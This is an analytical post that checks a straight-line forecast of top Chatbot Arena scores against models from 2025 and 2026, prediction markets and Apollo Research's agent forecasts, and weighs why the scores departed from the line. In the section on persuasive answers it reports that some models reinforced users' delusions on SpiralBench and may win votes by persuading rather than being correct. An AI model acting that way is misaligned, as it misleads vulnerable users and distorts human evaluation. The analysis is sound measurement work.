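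| Path to the test result | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through the arena score | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through the principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The path from date through arena score came second of six. Apollo chose this path for its forecasts because almost every leading model has an arena score, while the test results needed for the principal component are often missing. The path from compute through arena score was the worst, even though the compute fit had an R squared of 0.91 on the full data.

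### Why a good compute fit predicted badly

Repeating part of the exercise on arena scores alone helps explain this. Ordered by release date, the 38 models fall into groups of nine, nine, ten and ten. The first three groups contain 28 models and end in May 2024. Eight of those models are on the compute frontier, and a line fitted through them rises by 65 points per tenfold increase in scaled compute, with an R squared of 0.88.

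All six models on the final compute frontier came out in the months that followed, and this line underpredicted their scores by 42 to 113 points, with an average of 64. The slope was about right, but the line has no term for progress at constant compute. An in-sample R squared can't reveal this problem, because each new generation replaces the old one on the frontier and the refitted line moves up.

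The release-date line includes such gains automatically. When fitted to the same 28 models, it underpredicted the scores of the next three record-setters by 1, 18 and 6 points. Forecasting no change from the previous record would have underpredicted them by 13, 41 and 53 points. These results support using the line over a few months, but they depend partly on Vicuna's wrong release date. Without Vicuna, the line misses by 16 to 35 points.

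Drift can't be the whole explanation, because it also affects the other two compute paths, which did much better. Dolly may explain the rest. Its result on each of the six tests is within 10 percentage points of Vicuna's, but its arena score is 183 points lower. Dolly used the least scaled compute of the first nine models, so it sits at the bottom of the compute frontier and steepens the line. The slope in that window is 167 points per tenfold increase in compute, three times the slope on the full data.

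This did not affect the date path because the table wrongly dates Vicuna before Dolly, so Dolly never counts as a record-setter. With both dates corrected, the date line through the first nine models would rise by 522 points a year and overshoot the next record-setter, Qwen1.5-32B, by 186 points instead of 52. One wrong date may therefore explain much of the large gap between the two paths, 0.095 against 0.197.

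The backtests also covered short periods. Apollo Research acknowledged that some test windows lasted only two months and that it had little evidence about longer forecasts. With the grouping used above, every test model came out within about four and a half months after the last model used for fitting. Apollo's forecasts for AI agents extended to January 2028, three years after the newest model in its data.

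## Scoring the line on models released after it was fitted

The 159.42 line predicted scores about 50 points too low for three well-known models of mid-2025 and 70 to 100 points too high for the leaders of autumn 2026. Changes in Arena's scale explain at least half of the underestimate but none of the overestimate. A line refitted as new models came out would have predicted scores much better, with a slope of 70 to 80 points a year. Unless another source is named, the predictions, errors and refits below are calculated from published scores and release dates.

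### Predictions and outcomes

For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the 160th day of the year, or 2026 + 160/365 = 2026.438. For that date, the line predicts a score of 159.42 × 2026.438 − 321514.88 ≈ 1540. Each day adds only 0.44 points, so an error of a few days in the release date barely changes the prediction.

The first three scores in the table come from the forum post that published the line. The 2026 scores are from Arena's text leaderboard for 16 to 22 November 2026, as reproduced in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology news site. Gemini 3 Pro's score is from the leaderboard a few days earlier. Residuals are actual score minus predicted score. The last column gives the residuals after subtracting the 51-point offset between the paper's scores and the November 2026 leaderboard.

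| Model | Released | Line | Score | Raw residual | Corrected residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 28 May 2025 | 1375 | 1418 | +43 | −8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 1384 | 1455 | +71 | +20 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 7 August 2025 | 1406 | 1442 | +36 | −15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 1451 | 1486 | +35 | −16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 February 2026 | 1486 | 1503 | +17 | −34 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 1540 | 1504 | −36 | −87 |
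| Claude Opus 5.5 | 23 September 2026 | 1586 | 1506 | −80 | −131 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | 1589 | 1520 | −69 | −120 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026 | 1602 | 1527 | −75 | −126 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 1607 | 1503 | −104 | −155 |

Apollo Research foresaw the need for some correction, warning that a forecast in arena points only has meaning relative to the models rated when the forecast is made, because all the ratings might shift before a new model comes out.

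The dates for Fable 5 and Carbon come from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). For Gemini 3 Pro, Opus 4.6, Opus 5.5 and Argon, the table uses the day LMArena first listed the model on any of its leaderboards. Google offered Argon and Carbon only to selected users at first. Dating them by their general release would raise their predicted scores and make the misses larger.

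Three of the ten models (R1, GPT-5 and Fable 5.2) did not set a record. The line describes record-setters, so it should be somewhat too high for these three.

Random variation in the votes is small by comparison. Carbon's score has a margin of error of 10 points after about 4,300 votes, and Opus 4.6's has a margin of 3 after about 84,000. A week earlier, IT之家 listed Carbon at 1526 and Argon at 1522. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) gives the models' scores when they first took the lead, which were slightly higher: 1509 for Opus 5.5, 1525 for Argon and 1528 for Carbon. None of these differences is larger than 5 points.

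### Was the line too low in 2025?

The forum post's predictions for R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro match the release dates of later versions. DeepSeek updated R1 on 28 May 2025, and Google released the final version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June. The first versions came out on 20 January and 25 March, and the line gives 1319 and 1347 for those dates. Using them would make the raw residuals +99 and +108, and the corrected ones +48 and +57. The scores probably belong to the later versions, in which case the later dates are the better choice. Combining a first release date with a later version's score would repeat the mistake in the paper's entry for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

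With the later dates, the average residual for the forum post's three models is +50 before the correction and −1 after it, so the offset removes the whole shortfall if the post's scores include style control. Style control had become Arena's usual setting by August 2025. If the post's scores don't include it, the right offset is the 17 points measured in June 2025, and the average residual is still +33.

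Some leaders can be checked without the large offset because their scores were published before Arena made most of its changes. The top score for December 2024 comes from *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first*, a question on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, and the top score for May 2025 comes from a later question on the same site. The two scores in between come from the early April 2025 leaderboard.

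| Model | Released | Line | Score at the time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 20 November 2024 | 1293 | 1366 | +73 |
| Grok 3 (preview) | 17 February 2025 | 1332 | 1404 | +72 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 1336 | 1398 | +62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (May preview) | 6 May 2025 | 1366 | 1446 | +80 |

The last difference may include the 17-point change in the zero point, which happened some time between early April and late June. Subtracting those 17 points would still leave +63, so the best proprietary models were above the line in early 2025, by about as much as in 2024.

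These results also suggest that subtracting 51 points is too much for the newer models. Because the scale has become more compressed, a better conversion would stretch the scores as well as shift them.

Six leading models, from the first GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, have scores in both the June 2025 and November 2026 snapshots. A least-squares line through these pairs makes each point on the newer scale worth 1.43 points on the older one. Subtracting a further 17 points gives the paper's scale:

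score on paper's scale = 1310 + 1.43 × (November 2026 score − 1367)

On this conversion, R1 was 8 points above the 159.42 line, GPT-5 was 11 above and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 52 above, an average of +24. The conversion is rough, because it is off by 32 points for Grok 3 and treats the forum post's scores as if they were on the November 2026 scale. About half of the shortfall seems to remain, mostly because of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The remaining shortfall is no larger than the lead that proprietary models already had when the line was fitted, so the 2025 scores are not evidence that progress had sped up.

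R1 is the fairest test of the three because it is an open-weight model, and the line was probably fitted to open-weight models. The line was about right for R1, with a residual of −8 using the simple offset and +8 using the stretched scale.

### The overshoot in 2026

The forum post's author knew of no frontier model at or below the line. Claude Opus 4.6 was still 17 points above it in February 2026, before any correction, but Fable 5 was 36 points below it in June.

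From Opus 4.6 in February to Opus 5.5 in late September, the highest score rose by 3 points, from 1503 to 1506, while the line rose by 100. Google's Argon and Carbon then raised the highest score by 21 points in about five weeks. This was faster than the line's slope, but it closed only a small part of the gap.

The choice of conversion changes the size of the overshoot. Carbon is 75 points below the line on raw scores, 63 below on the stretched scale and 126 below with the simple offset. The stretched scores are close to the raw ones around 1500 because the stretch and the shift cancel out there. The stretched figure requires extrapolating the conversion about 80 points above the highest score used to fit it.

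Comparing the line with open-weight models alone would not make its prediction more accurate. The highest score of any model in November 2026 was 1527, so every open-weight model was at least as far below the line as the top-scoring model.

### How large the errors were

Across all ten models, the mean raw error is −16 points and the mean absolute error is 57. The mean raw error is small only because the line was too low for the older models and too high for the newer ones, so the errors partly cancel. With the offset, the mean error is −67 and the mean absolute error is 71.

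The 95% prediction interval, taken from the nine-model fit that closely matches this line, widens from about ±68 points in May 2025 to ±105 in November 2026. Nine of the ten raw scores fall inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro is outside by 2 points, and Fable 5.2 is inside by 1. With the offset, only six are inside, because the four newest models all fall below the interval. Nine out of ten is limited evidence that the line predicts well, because the interval is 210 points wide by November 2026, which is more than a year of progress at the line's pace. The ten models are also related to each other, so they aren't ten independent tests.

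Apollo Research's forecasts for AI agents almost certainly rest on the 77-point line instead. Here are the mean absolute errors of both lines on the same ten models:

| Line | Raw scores | Offset of 51 | Stretched scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 159.42 points a year | 57 | 71 | 45 |
| 77 points a year | 70 | 22 | 65 |

With the simple offset, the 77-point line predicted the new scores very well. All ten models fall inside its prediction interval, and it was 12 points too low for Carbon, which was released almost two years after the newest model in the line's data. On the stretched scale, it was too low for every model, by 65 points on average, and the steeper line did better. We can't tell from the published scores which line predicted better overall, because that depends on how the old scale converts to the new one. By late 2026, the leaders' stretched scores lie roughly halfway between the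 two lines.

### Comparison with two rivals

A forecast should also beat simple alternatives, such as predicting that the next leading model will equal the current record, or refitting the line before every release using the record-setters known by then.

Both can be tested on the November 2026 scale, which avoids the conversion problem. The first refit uses the first GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, the first GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1, GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it uses the score of 1452 that Good Judgment Open recorded on 10 November 2025. The line fitted to these seven models rises by 79 points a year and predicts 1481 for Gemini 3 Pro. Each new record-setter is then added to the data for the next prediction.

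| Model | Score | Current record | Error | Refitted line | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1486 | 1452 | +34 | 1481 | +5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 | 1486 | +17 | 1501 | +2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1504 | 1503 | +1 | 1529 | −25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1506 | 1504 | +2 | 1543 | −37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 | 1506 | +14 | 1533 | −13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 | 1520 | +7 | 1536 | −9 |
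| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 | 1527 | −24 | 1536 | −33 |

On these seven models, the mean absolute error is 14 points for the current record and 18 for the refitted line. For the 159.42 line, it is 59 points on raw scores and 96 with the offset.

This comparison favours the other methods, which use information up to each release, while the 159.42 line uses data only up to 2024. The refitted line has a further advantage because it uses the older models' Arena scores from November 2026, which a forecaster in 2025 could not have known. The list also omits some leaders, such as the ChatGPT version that ranked first in December 2024.

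Using the current record as the forecast is hard to beat one release ahead, since most new leaders improve on the last one by only a few points. This method does worse over longer periods because it leaves out progress. In November 2025 it would have given 1452 for the leader a year later, 75 points below Carbon's score. The line through the first seven models gives 1556 for Carbon's release date, 29 points too high. So a straight line was useful a year ahead if the forecaster had fitted it to recent leaders on the current scale.

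Refitting also shows the slowdown in the data. The slope is 79 to 81 points a year in the first three fits and 70 in the last.

### What traders expected

Polymarket, a prediction market, let people bet on the top arena score. A share pays one dollar if the event happens, so its price can be read as a probability. Most of these markets use scores without style control, so they can't be settled from the leaderboard used for the table of predictions and outcomes.

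Struct's *Will any AI model reach 1500 on Chatbot Arena by Dec 31* shows about $709,000 of trading by 748 people in a market on whether any model would reach 1500 by the end of 2025. The last trades put "No" at 99.9%, so almost certainly no model did. The 159.42 line is also below 1500 at the end of the year, at 1470, or 1487 with the 17-point offset for scores without style control.

The same threshold for the end of 2026 resolved "Yes", and Polymarket's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31* (2026) already showed it at 100% in May. The line reaches 1500 in March 2026, or at the end of January with the 17-point offset. It did well on both questions.

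Traders thought high scores in the rest of 2026 were much less likely than the line implies. In May they gave a 32% chance that a model would reach 1550 by the end of the year and an 18% chance that one would reach 1600. Later prices, in Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31*, were 26.5% and 13%. The line predicts 1629 for the end of December. With its fitted uncertainty, that implies a chance of more than 90% for 1550 and roughly 70% for 1600.

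These markets were still open in late November, when the top style-controlled score was 1527. If no model reaches 1550 by the end of the year, the traders' probabilities will have been much better than the line's.

In July, the line was already at 1560, but traders were unsure whether any model would reach even 1520. Orrery's *Will any AI model reach a Chatbot Arena score* (2026) lists that threshold at 64% on 24 July. Argon passed 1520 on the style-controlled leaderboard two months later.

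In a smaller market, with about $2,400 of trading, traders bet on the first score of Anthropic's new Mythos class of models. Polymarket's *Claude Mythos* shows a 90% chance of at least 1490, 22% for 1500 and 8% for 1510. Claude Fable 5, the first public model of that class, joined the text leaderboard on 10 June 2026. By 14 June the price for 1510 had dropped to zero, according to Orrery. The line predicted 1540 for Fable 5, far above what traders thought likely.

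### How the forecasts for AI agents turned out

Apollo Research made two kinds of forecast of how well AI agents would perform in January 2026. One was for a simple agent with a command line, a Python shell, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. The other was for the best agent software that anyone had reported. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple agent and 62% with the best public one.

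Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports results from the end of 2025 and the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* has forecasts on two of the same questions from a small group of forecasters on its site, 12 for SWE-bench Verified and 8 for Cybench. The "Apollo" column shows the forecast for the best agents, except on RE-Bench, where it shows the only forecast made.

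| Test | Best score before the forecasts | Apollo | Survey median | Metaculus | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 89.3% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 70.3% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research; experts score 1) | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | no forecast | 1.13 |

Apollo's forecast was 6 percentage points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 too low on Cybench. The survey median missed in the same direction on both tests, by slightly more. The Metaculus forecast was less accurate than Apollo's on SWE-bench Verified but more accurate on Cybench. Apollo's formula therefore did about as well as people who could use any evidence. It was also more accurate than a forecast of no change, which would have been 9 points too low on SWE-bench Verified and 47 too low on Cybench.

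Forecasts of SWE-bench Verified scores were often too high. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* reports that its scenario put the best agents at 85% by mid-2025, but the actual top score was 74.5%.

Apollo's forecast for RE-Bench was far too low, while the survey median was almost exactly right. Apollo had warned that its forecast might be too conservative because it relied on scores from lightly tuned agents. The comparison is imperfect because the result of 1.13 is for Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. By this measure, Apollo's central date for matching human experts was about a year too late, though the result fell within its 95% interval.

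The simple-agent forecasts, 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench, are harder to score because the published results are for the best agents, which should score higher whether or not the forecasts were right. A fair test would be to run the models of January 2026 in Apollo's simple agent.

The 77-point line predicted a score of 1401 for the best model of January 2026. Gemini 3 Pro, the actual leader, converts to 1435 with the simple offset and 1480 on the stretched scale. At those scores, the curve for the simple agent gives success rates of 65% and 77% on SWE-bench Verified. By itself, underestimating the arena score therefore lowered the SWE-bench Verified forecast by 11 to 23 percentage points.

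Apollo also forecast when the best agents would solve 90% of SWE-bench Verified. Its central estimate was March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Claude Mythos Preview solved 93.9%, according to Codesota's *Claude Mythos Preview*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) dates the model to 7 April 2026. The central estimate was therefore at most about a month early, or too late if another model had passed 90% before March.

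## Explaining why scores left the line

Changes in Arena's scale and the lead proprietary models already had in 2024 can explain most of the line's underestimates in 2025. The other proposed causes of that year's high scores are reasoning models, selective publication and persuasive answers. The overestimates in 2026 need a different explanation. By late 2026 the best text scores had almost stopped rising, although the same companies' models kept improving at programming and on combined measures of capability. The gaps, win rates and yearly rates below are calculated from published scores unless another source is named.

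### Reasoning models

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, which is also when the data used to fit the 159.42 line end. If reasoning caused the high scores of 2025, reasoning models should score well above the line, and models without reasoning should score close to it.

Reasoning sped up progress on tests with right answers. According to Epoch AI, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

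Arena voters cared much less about reasoning. GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, is 5 points behind o1 on the index (137.6 against 142.7) but 43 points ahead on Arena (1445 against 1402 in November 2026). In early 2025, GPT-4.5 was 62 points above the 159.42 line, and an ordinary version of ChatGPT-4o from November 2024 was 73 points above the line.

Pairs of entries for the same model also show a small effect from reasoning effort. On Arena's leaderboard of 22 November 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each score 7 points higher at high effort than in their standard versions, similar to the differences on the January leaderboard.

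Reasoning helps more when the requests are hard. In November 2025 Arena opened Arena Expert, a leaderboard that counts only the most demanding requests, about 5.5% of the total according to LMArena. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared 139 models' expert scores with their general scores, using data from 1 December 2025. The median reasoning model scored 15 points higher on expert requests than in general, and the median non-reasoning model scored 9 points lower. Because expert requests are only about a twentieth of the total, this 24-point difference can't raise the main score by much.

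Reasoning therefore explains little of the excess in 2025, apart from anything that ordinary models gained from the same training methods.

### Publishing the best of many variants

Arena lets companies test unreleased models under false names. A company can submit several variants, see their scores in private and release the one voters like best. The published score would then be higher than a typical variant's.

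Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tried to measure how common this was. They combined records of about 2 million votes on 243 models with 5,800 comparisons they collected from the site between January and March 2025. In the run-up to its Llama 4 release, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena, and they disclose this in the paper.

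One of the 27 variants ranked second when it went public, according to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that this variant was not the model people could download. The downloadable Llama 4 Maverick ranked 260th in November 2026, behind Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released nine months before Maverick.

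The size of the advantage depends on how many variants a company tests and how much their measured scores differ. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the best of N variants will on average score

average + m × s

where m depends only on N. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27.

Even identical variants get different scores by chance. After about 3,000 votes, a score has a margin of error of 11 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 5.6. In the last column of this table, the variants also differ in real strength, with an assumed standard deviation of 20 points. The combined standard deviation is s = √(20² + 5.6²), or 20.8.

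| Variants tested | m | Expected gain if all are equally good | Expected gain if they really differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9 | 32 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 10 | 39 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 11 | 42 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 13 | 47 |

The gain from equally good variants is luck, and it disappears as new people vote. Most of the gain in the last column would remain, because Arena's voters actually prefer the chosen variant. With 27 variants, new votes would remove only about 3 of the 42 points.

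Singh and colleagues ran the same kind of simulation. They report a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text, but about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary box. The formula above implies standard deviations of 27 and 65 points for these results, so they can't describe the same set of variants.

LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary and unrelated to real Arena scores. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, fading to zero as new votes arrive. That is close to the 13 points in the table for equally good variants. LMArena also said that any company could test as many variants as the site had room for, under a policy it had published in March 2024.

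Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model that had done about equally well in Cohere's own tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. This 38-point gap is a little larger than chance would normally produce, so voters probably preferred one version.

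The dispute is largely about whether such a preference counts as a distortion. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. But a variant can win on Arena by suiting its voters' tastes, without being better at anything else. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first reply did not address this. He wanted the leaderboard to show how many variants a company had tested and what the unreleased ones had scored.

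If luck in private tests had raised the 2025 scores, they should have fallen as new votes came in. The scores of GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 did not fall relative to those of other models between April and June 2025, but both models had already been public for over a month by April, so their scores may have fallen earlier. The leaders of autumn 2026 lost between 1 and 5 points after taking the lead. Luck therefore seems to have added a few points at most.

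Nobody outside Arena can measure the lasting part of the gain without the scores of the unreleased variants. That part would explain a departure from the line only if companies selected more heavily among variants in 2025 than in 2024, when proprietary models were already above the line.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every variant's score and to limit how many private variants a company can test at once, for example to three. Arena did neither. Instead, if a company tests more than ten variants in parallel, Arena treats the released model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes (LMArena, 2025). This corrects for lucky scores but not for models tuned to voters' tastes.

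### Unequal sampling and training on Arena data

Arena also showed some companies' models far more often than others'. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the maximum for a model from Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. LMArena says the differences arise because it shows the best models more often.

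Extra votes do not raise a score directly, but companies receive the requests sent to their models and can learn from them. Of the requests from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures that differed only in their share of Arena data (0%, 30% or 70%). They tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena requests. GPT-4o judged the answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

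| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

If these were Arena votes, the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% would equal a gain of about 200 points. LMArena rejected that reading because no human voted in the experiment. The experiment also started with a small model that had no Arena data, which has much more to learn about what Arena users like than a leading company's chatbot already trained on large numbers of conversations. The experiment shows that a model can get much better at Arena-style requests without knowing more, but it doesn't show how much of any company's 2025 score came about this way.

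### Persuasive answers

The forum post that published the 159.42 line suggests that scores left it because models had become more persuasive. Developers train models on human ratings, and people may give high ratings to answers that sound convincing. The most convincing answer to an easy question is usually right, but on harder questions it can be wrong, and models may then score higher by being persuasive rather than correct.

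The post's evidence comes from tests of how models treat vulnerable users. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 did badly on SpiralBench, which measures sycophancy and the encouragement of delusions, and both strongly tended to reinforce users' delusions. Their Arena scores were also 71 and 43 points above the line, respectively, before any correction for changes in the scale.

But GPT-5, which the post does not include among the models with this problem, was 36 points above the line, almost as far as R1. A problem that affects only some models can't explain why nearly all of them scored above the line. Three models are also too few to show whether sycophantic models tend to score higher.

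In a larger test, Liu (2026) tried to predict the winners of about 98,000 individual Arena votes from 11 features of the text, including length, formatting, hedging and a sycophancy score. Given one winning and one losing comparison, the predictions ranked the winning one higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Length mattered most, and sycophancy had no detectable effect (p = 0.72). This is evidence against simple flattery as a cause, but a count of surface features could easily miss a confident tone or a misleading argument.

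Tone had certainly changed. In a post about adjusting scores for sentiment, Arena noted that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones.

If a model wins by persuading people who can't judge its answers, it should do worse on expert requests, whose authors are more likely to notice errors. Gemini 2.5 models, the forum post's main example, scored 14 to 40 points higher on LMArena's expert requests than on general ones, which contradicts this explanation. DeepSeek's R1 models scored 1 to 6 points lower, too little to explain a score 43 points above the line. The drops were larger for Grok 4.1 (25 points), the latest version of ChatGPT-4o (18) and other versions of GPT-4o (29 to 39). Persuasion or style may have helped those models with general voters.

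To settle the question, researchers could write each answer in a plain and a persuasive version with the same content, then measure how many votes the persuasive version gains. The hypothesis would fail if the gain were small, or if it were no larger with 2025 models' writing than with older models' writing. The hypothesis also fits 2026 badly, because it doesn't explain why scores would stop rising.

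### Text scores stalled while other measures rose

Anthropic's Fable models show the stall most clearly. In the table that IT之家 reproduced for 16 to 22 November 2026, Fable 5 scores 1504 on text, and Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 both score 1503. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November.

Fable 5.2 is first on Arena's web-development leaderboard, with a score of 1824. According to LMArena's changelog, Fable 5 joined Arena's programming leaderboard in June and Fable 5.1 joined the web-development leaderboard in September. Neither is in the web-development top ten, where the tenth model scores 1743. If both are still listed, Fable 5.2 leads each by at least 81 points and would win at least 61% of comparisons with either.

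Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains that in web development, voters compare two websites that models built from the same request. The voting site shows applications even if they contain errors, so voters can see when something is broken.

These are the models for which IT之家 gives both scores in the same week. The two leaderboards use separate scales, so only differences between scores in the same column are meaningful. A few models ran at different effort settings on the two leaderboards.

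| Model | Text | Web development |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 | 1769 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 | 1765 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1506 | 1819 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 | 1824 |
| Kimi K3 | 1488 | 1659 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 1484 | 1670 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1482 | 1683 |

The text scores span 45 points, while the web-development scores span 165. Fable 5.2 would win 53% of text comparisons with Qwen 3.8 Max, but 71% of web-development comparisons.

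The Epoch Capabilities Index does not use votes. Epoch AI sets its scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The value for Fable 5.2 comes from Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026, and the others from the institute's table of index scores.

| Model | Released | Index | Arena text score, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 126.2 | 1288 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 1402 |
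| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 1486 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 1503 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 1504 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 1503 |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, Arena scores rose by 215 points and the index by 29, or about 7.5 Arena points per index point. The ratio was similar in each step (6.9, 8.1 and 8.9). From Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.2, the index rose by another 19 points, but the Arena score did not rise.

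The records on the two scales tell much the same story:

| Period | Arena text record, points a year | Index record, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to February 2026 | 81 | 14 |
| February to November 2026 | 33 | 23 |

In the first period, scores on both scales rose at about their long-run pace. At 7.5 Arena points per index point, the index's trend of 14 points a year would equal about 105 Arena points a year. Since February 2026, the Arena record has risen at less than a third of that rate. The index figure for the second period depends heavily on Fable 5.2, which beat the previous record by 5 points, but even the June model was above the trend of 14 points a year.

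General progress therefore did not slow down, so scores must have left the line because of what text votes measure or what developers improved. Arena's new votes from direct chats don't explain the change either, since they should have widened the gaps between models.

### Whether voters can still tell the best answers apart

Many requests on Arena are ordinary, such as a short explanation or a polite email. When both models handle such a request well, a voter has little reason to prefer either answer and may choose almost at random, which narrows the gap between the models' scores.

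Suppose model A would win 80% of the comparisons in which voters can judge the difference, but in half of all comparisons they can't and effectively flip a coin. A's measured win rate is

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%

A win rate of 80% corresponds to a lead of 241 points and one of 65% to a lead of 108, so more than half of the gap disappears. Other shares give these results:

| Share of votes that are coin flips | Measured win rate | Measured lead |
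|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 241 |
| 25% | 72.5% | 168 |
| 50% | 65% | 108 |
| 75% | 57.5% | 53 |
| 90% | 53% | 21 |

Ties have the same effect on average.

If a constant share of votes were coin flips, scores would still rise in a straight line, only more slowly, because the gap between each pair of successive leaders would shrink by a similar proportion. Coin flips can explain the flattening of 2026 only if their share grew as models improved. This is plausible, because each new generation handles more requests well enough that the next one can't do noticeably better.

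If real differences between models don't show up on ordinary requests, models with similar general scores should separate on the expert leaderboard, and some do. On general requests, Grok 4.1 scored 1465 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460, so each would win about half of their comparisons. On expert requests, Opus 4.5 scored 1545 and Grok 4.1 scored 1440, a 105-point lead that gives Opus 4.5 about 65% of the votes.

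Progress over time also looks faster on expert requests, at least for some companies. Claude 3 Opus and the Claude 3.5 models scored 5 to 15 points lower on expert requests than on general ones, while Opus 4.5 scored 85 points higher. The gap between Opus 4.5 and the older Claude models is therefore 90 to 100 points wider on expert requests. OpenAI's GPT-4 generation similarly scored 13 to 39 points lower on expert requests, while its later reasoning models and GPT-5 series scored 14 to 35 points higher.

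The pattern has exceptions, since xAI's Grok 4 gained 22 points with experts and the newer Grok 4.1 lost 25. The data show that ordinary requests can hide large differences, but they are from December 2025, before the flattening, so they can't show that this became more common in 2026.

Liu's study seems to offer more direct evidence. It compared models whose overall win rates differed by no more than 5 percentage points. Response length and formatting predicted the winner at 0.585, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. This was slightly better than the 0.53 from knowing which models were competing, which was almost guaranteed to be near 0.5 because the models were so closely matched. Voters who choose between equally strong models are therefore not choosing entirely at random. They may be responding to layout, or to better content that happens to come with better layout.

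A bigger problem is that more than 90% of votes would have to be coin flips to fully explain why Fable 5.2 and Opus 4.6 have the same score. At 7.5 Arena points for each index point, Fable 5.2 should lead by about 140 points and win 69% of comparisons. The margins of error allow a real lead of about 10 points at most, or a win rate of 51.4%.

Random voting also can't reverse the order of two models. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Fable 5.2 by 24 points on text but trails it by 55 on web development, and both gaps are larger than the margins of error. Text voters can evidently tell the two models apart.

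### Whether developers turned from chat to agents

The rival explanation is that developers now put most of their effort into agents, which write software and carry out long tasks. Training for such work may do little to improve the short answers that Arena's text voters see. If so, companies that concentrate on agents should rise on the programming and agent leaderboards but not on the text leaderboard, while companies that still work on chat should keep improving on text.

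OpenAI's results fit this explanation well. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Fable 5.2 later passed, and Astra has been on Arena's text leaderboard since September. But as of 22 November 2026, no OpenAI model is in Arena's top 15 for text, so Astra must score below 1493. Opus 4.6 came out seven months before Astra and is 14 points lower on the index, but it scores at least 10 points higher for text. OpenAI does better on web development, where it has four of the top ten places.

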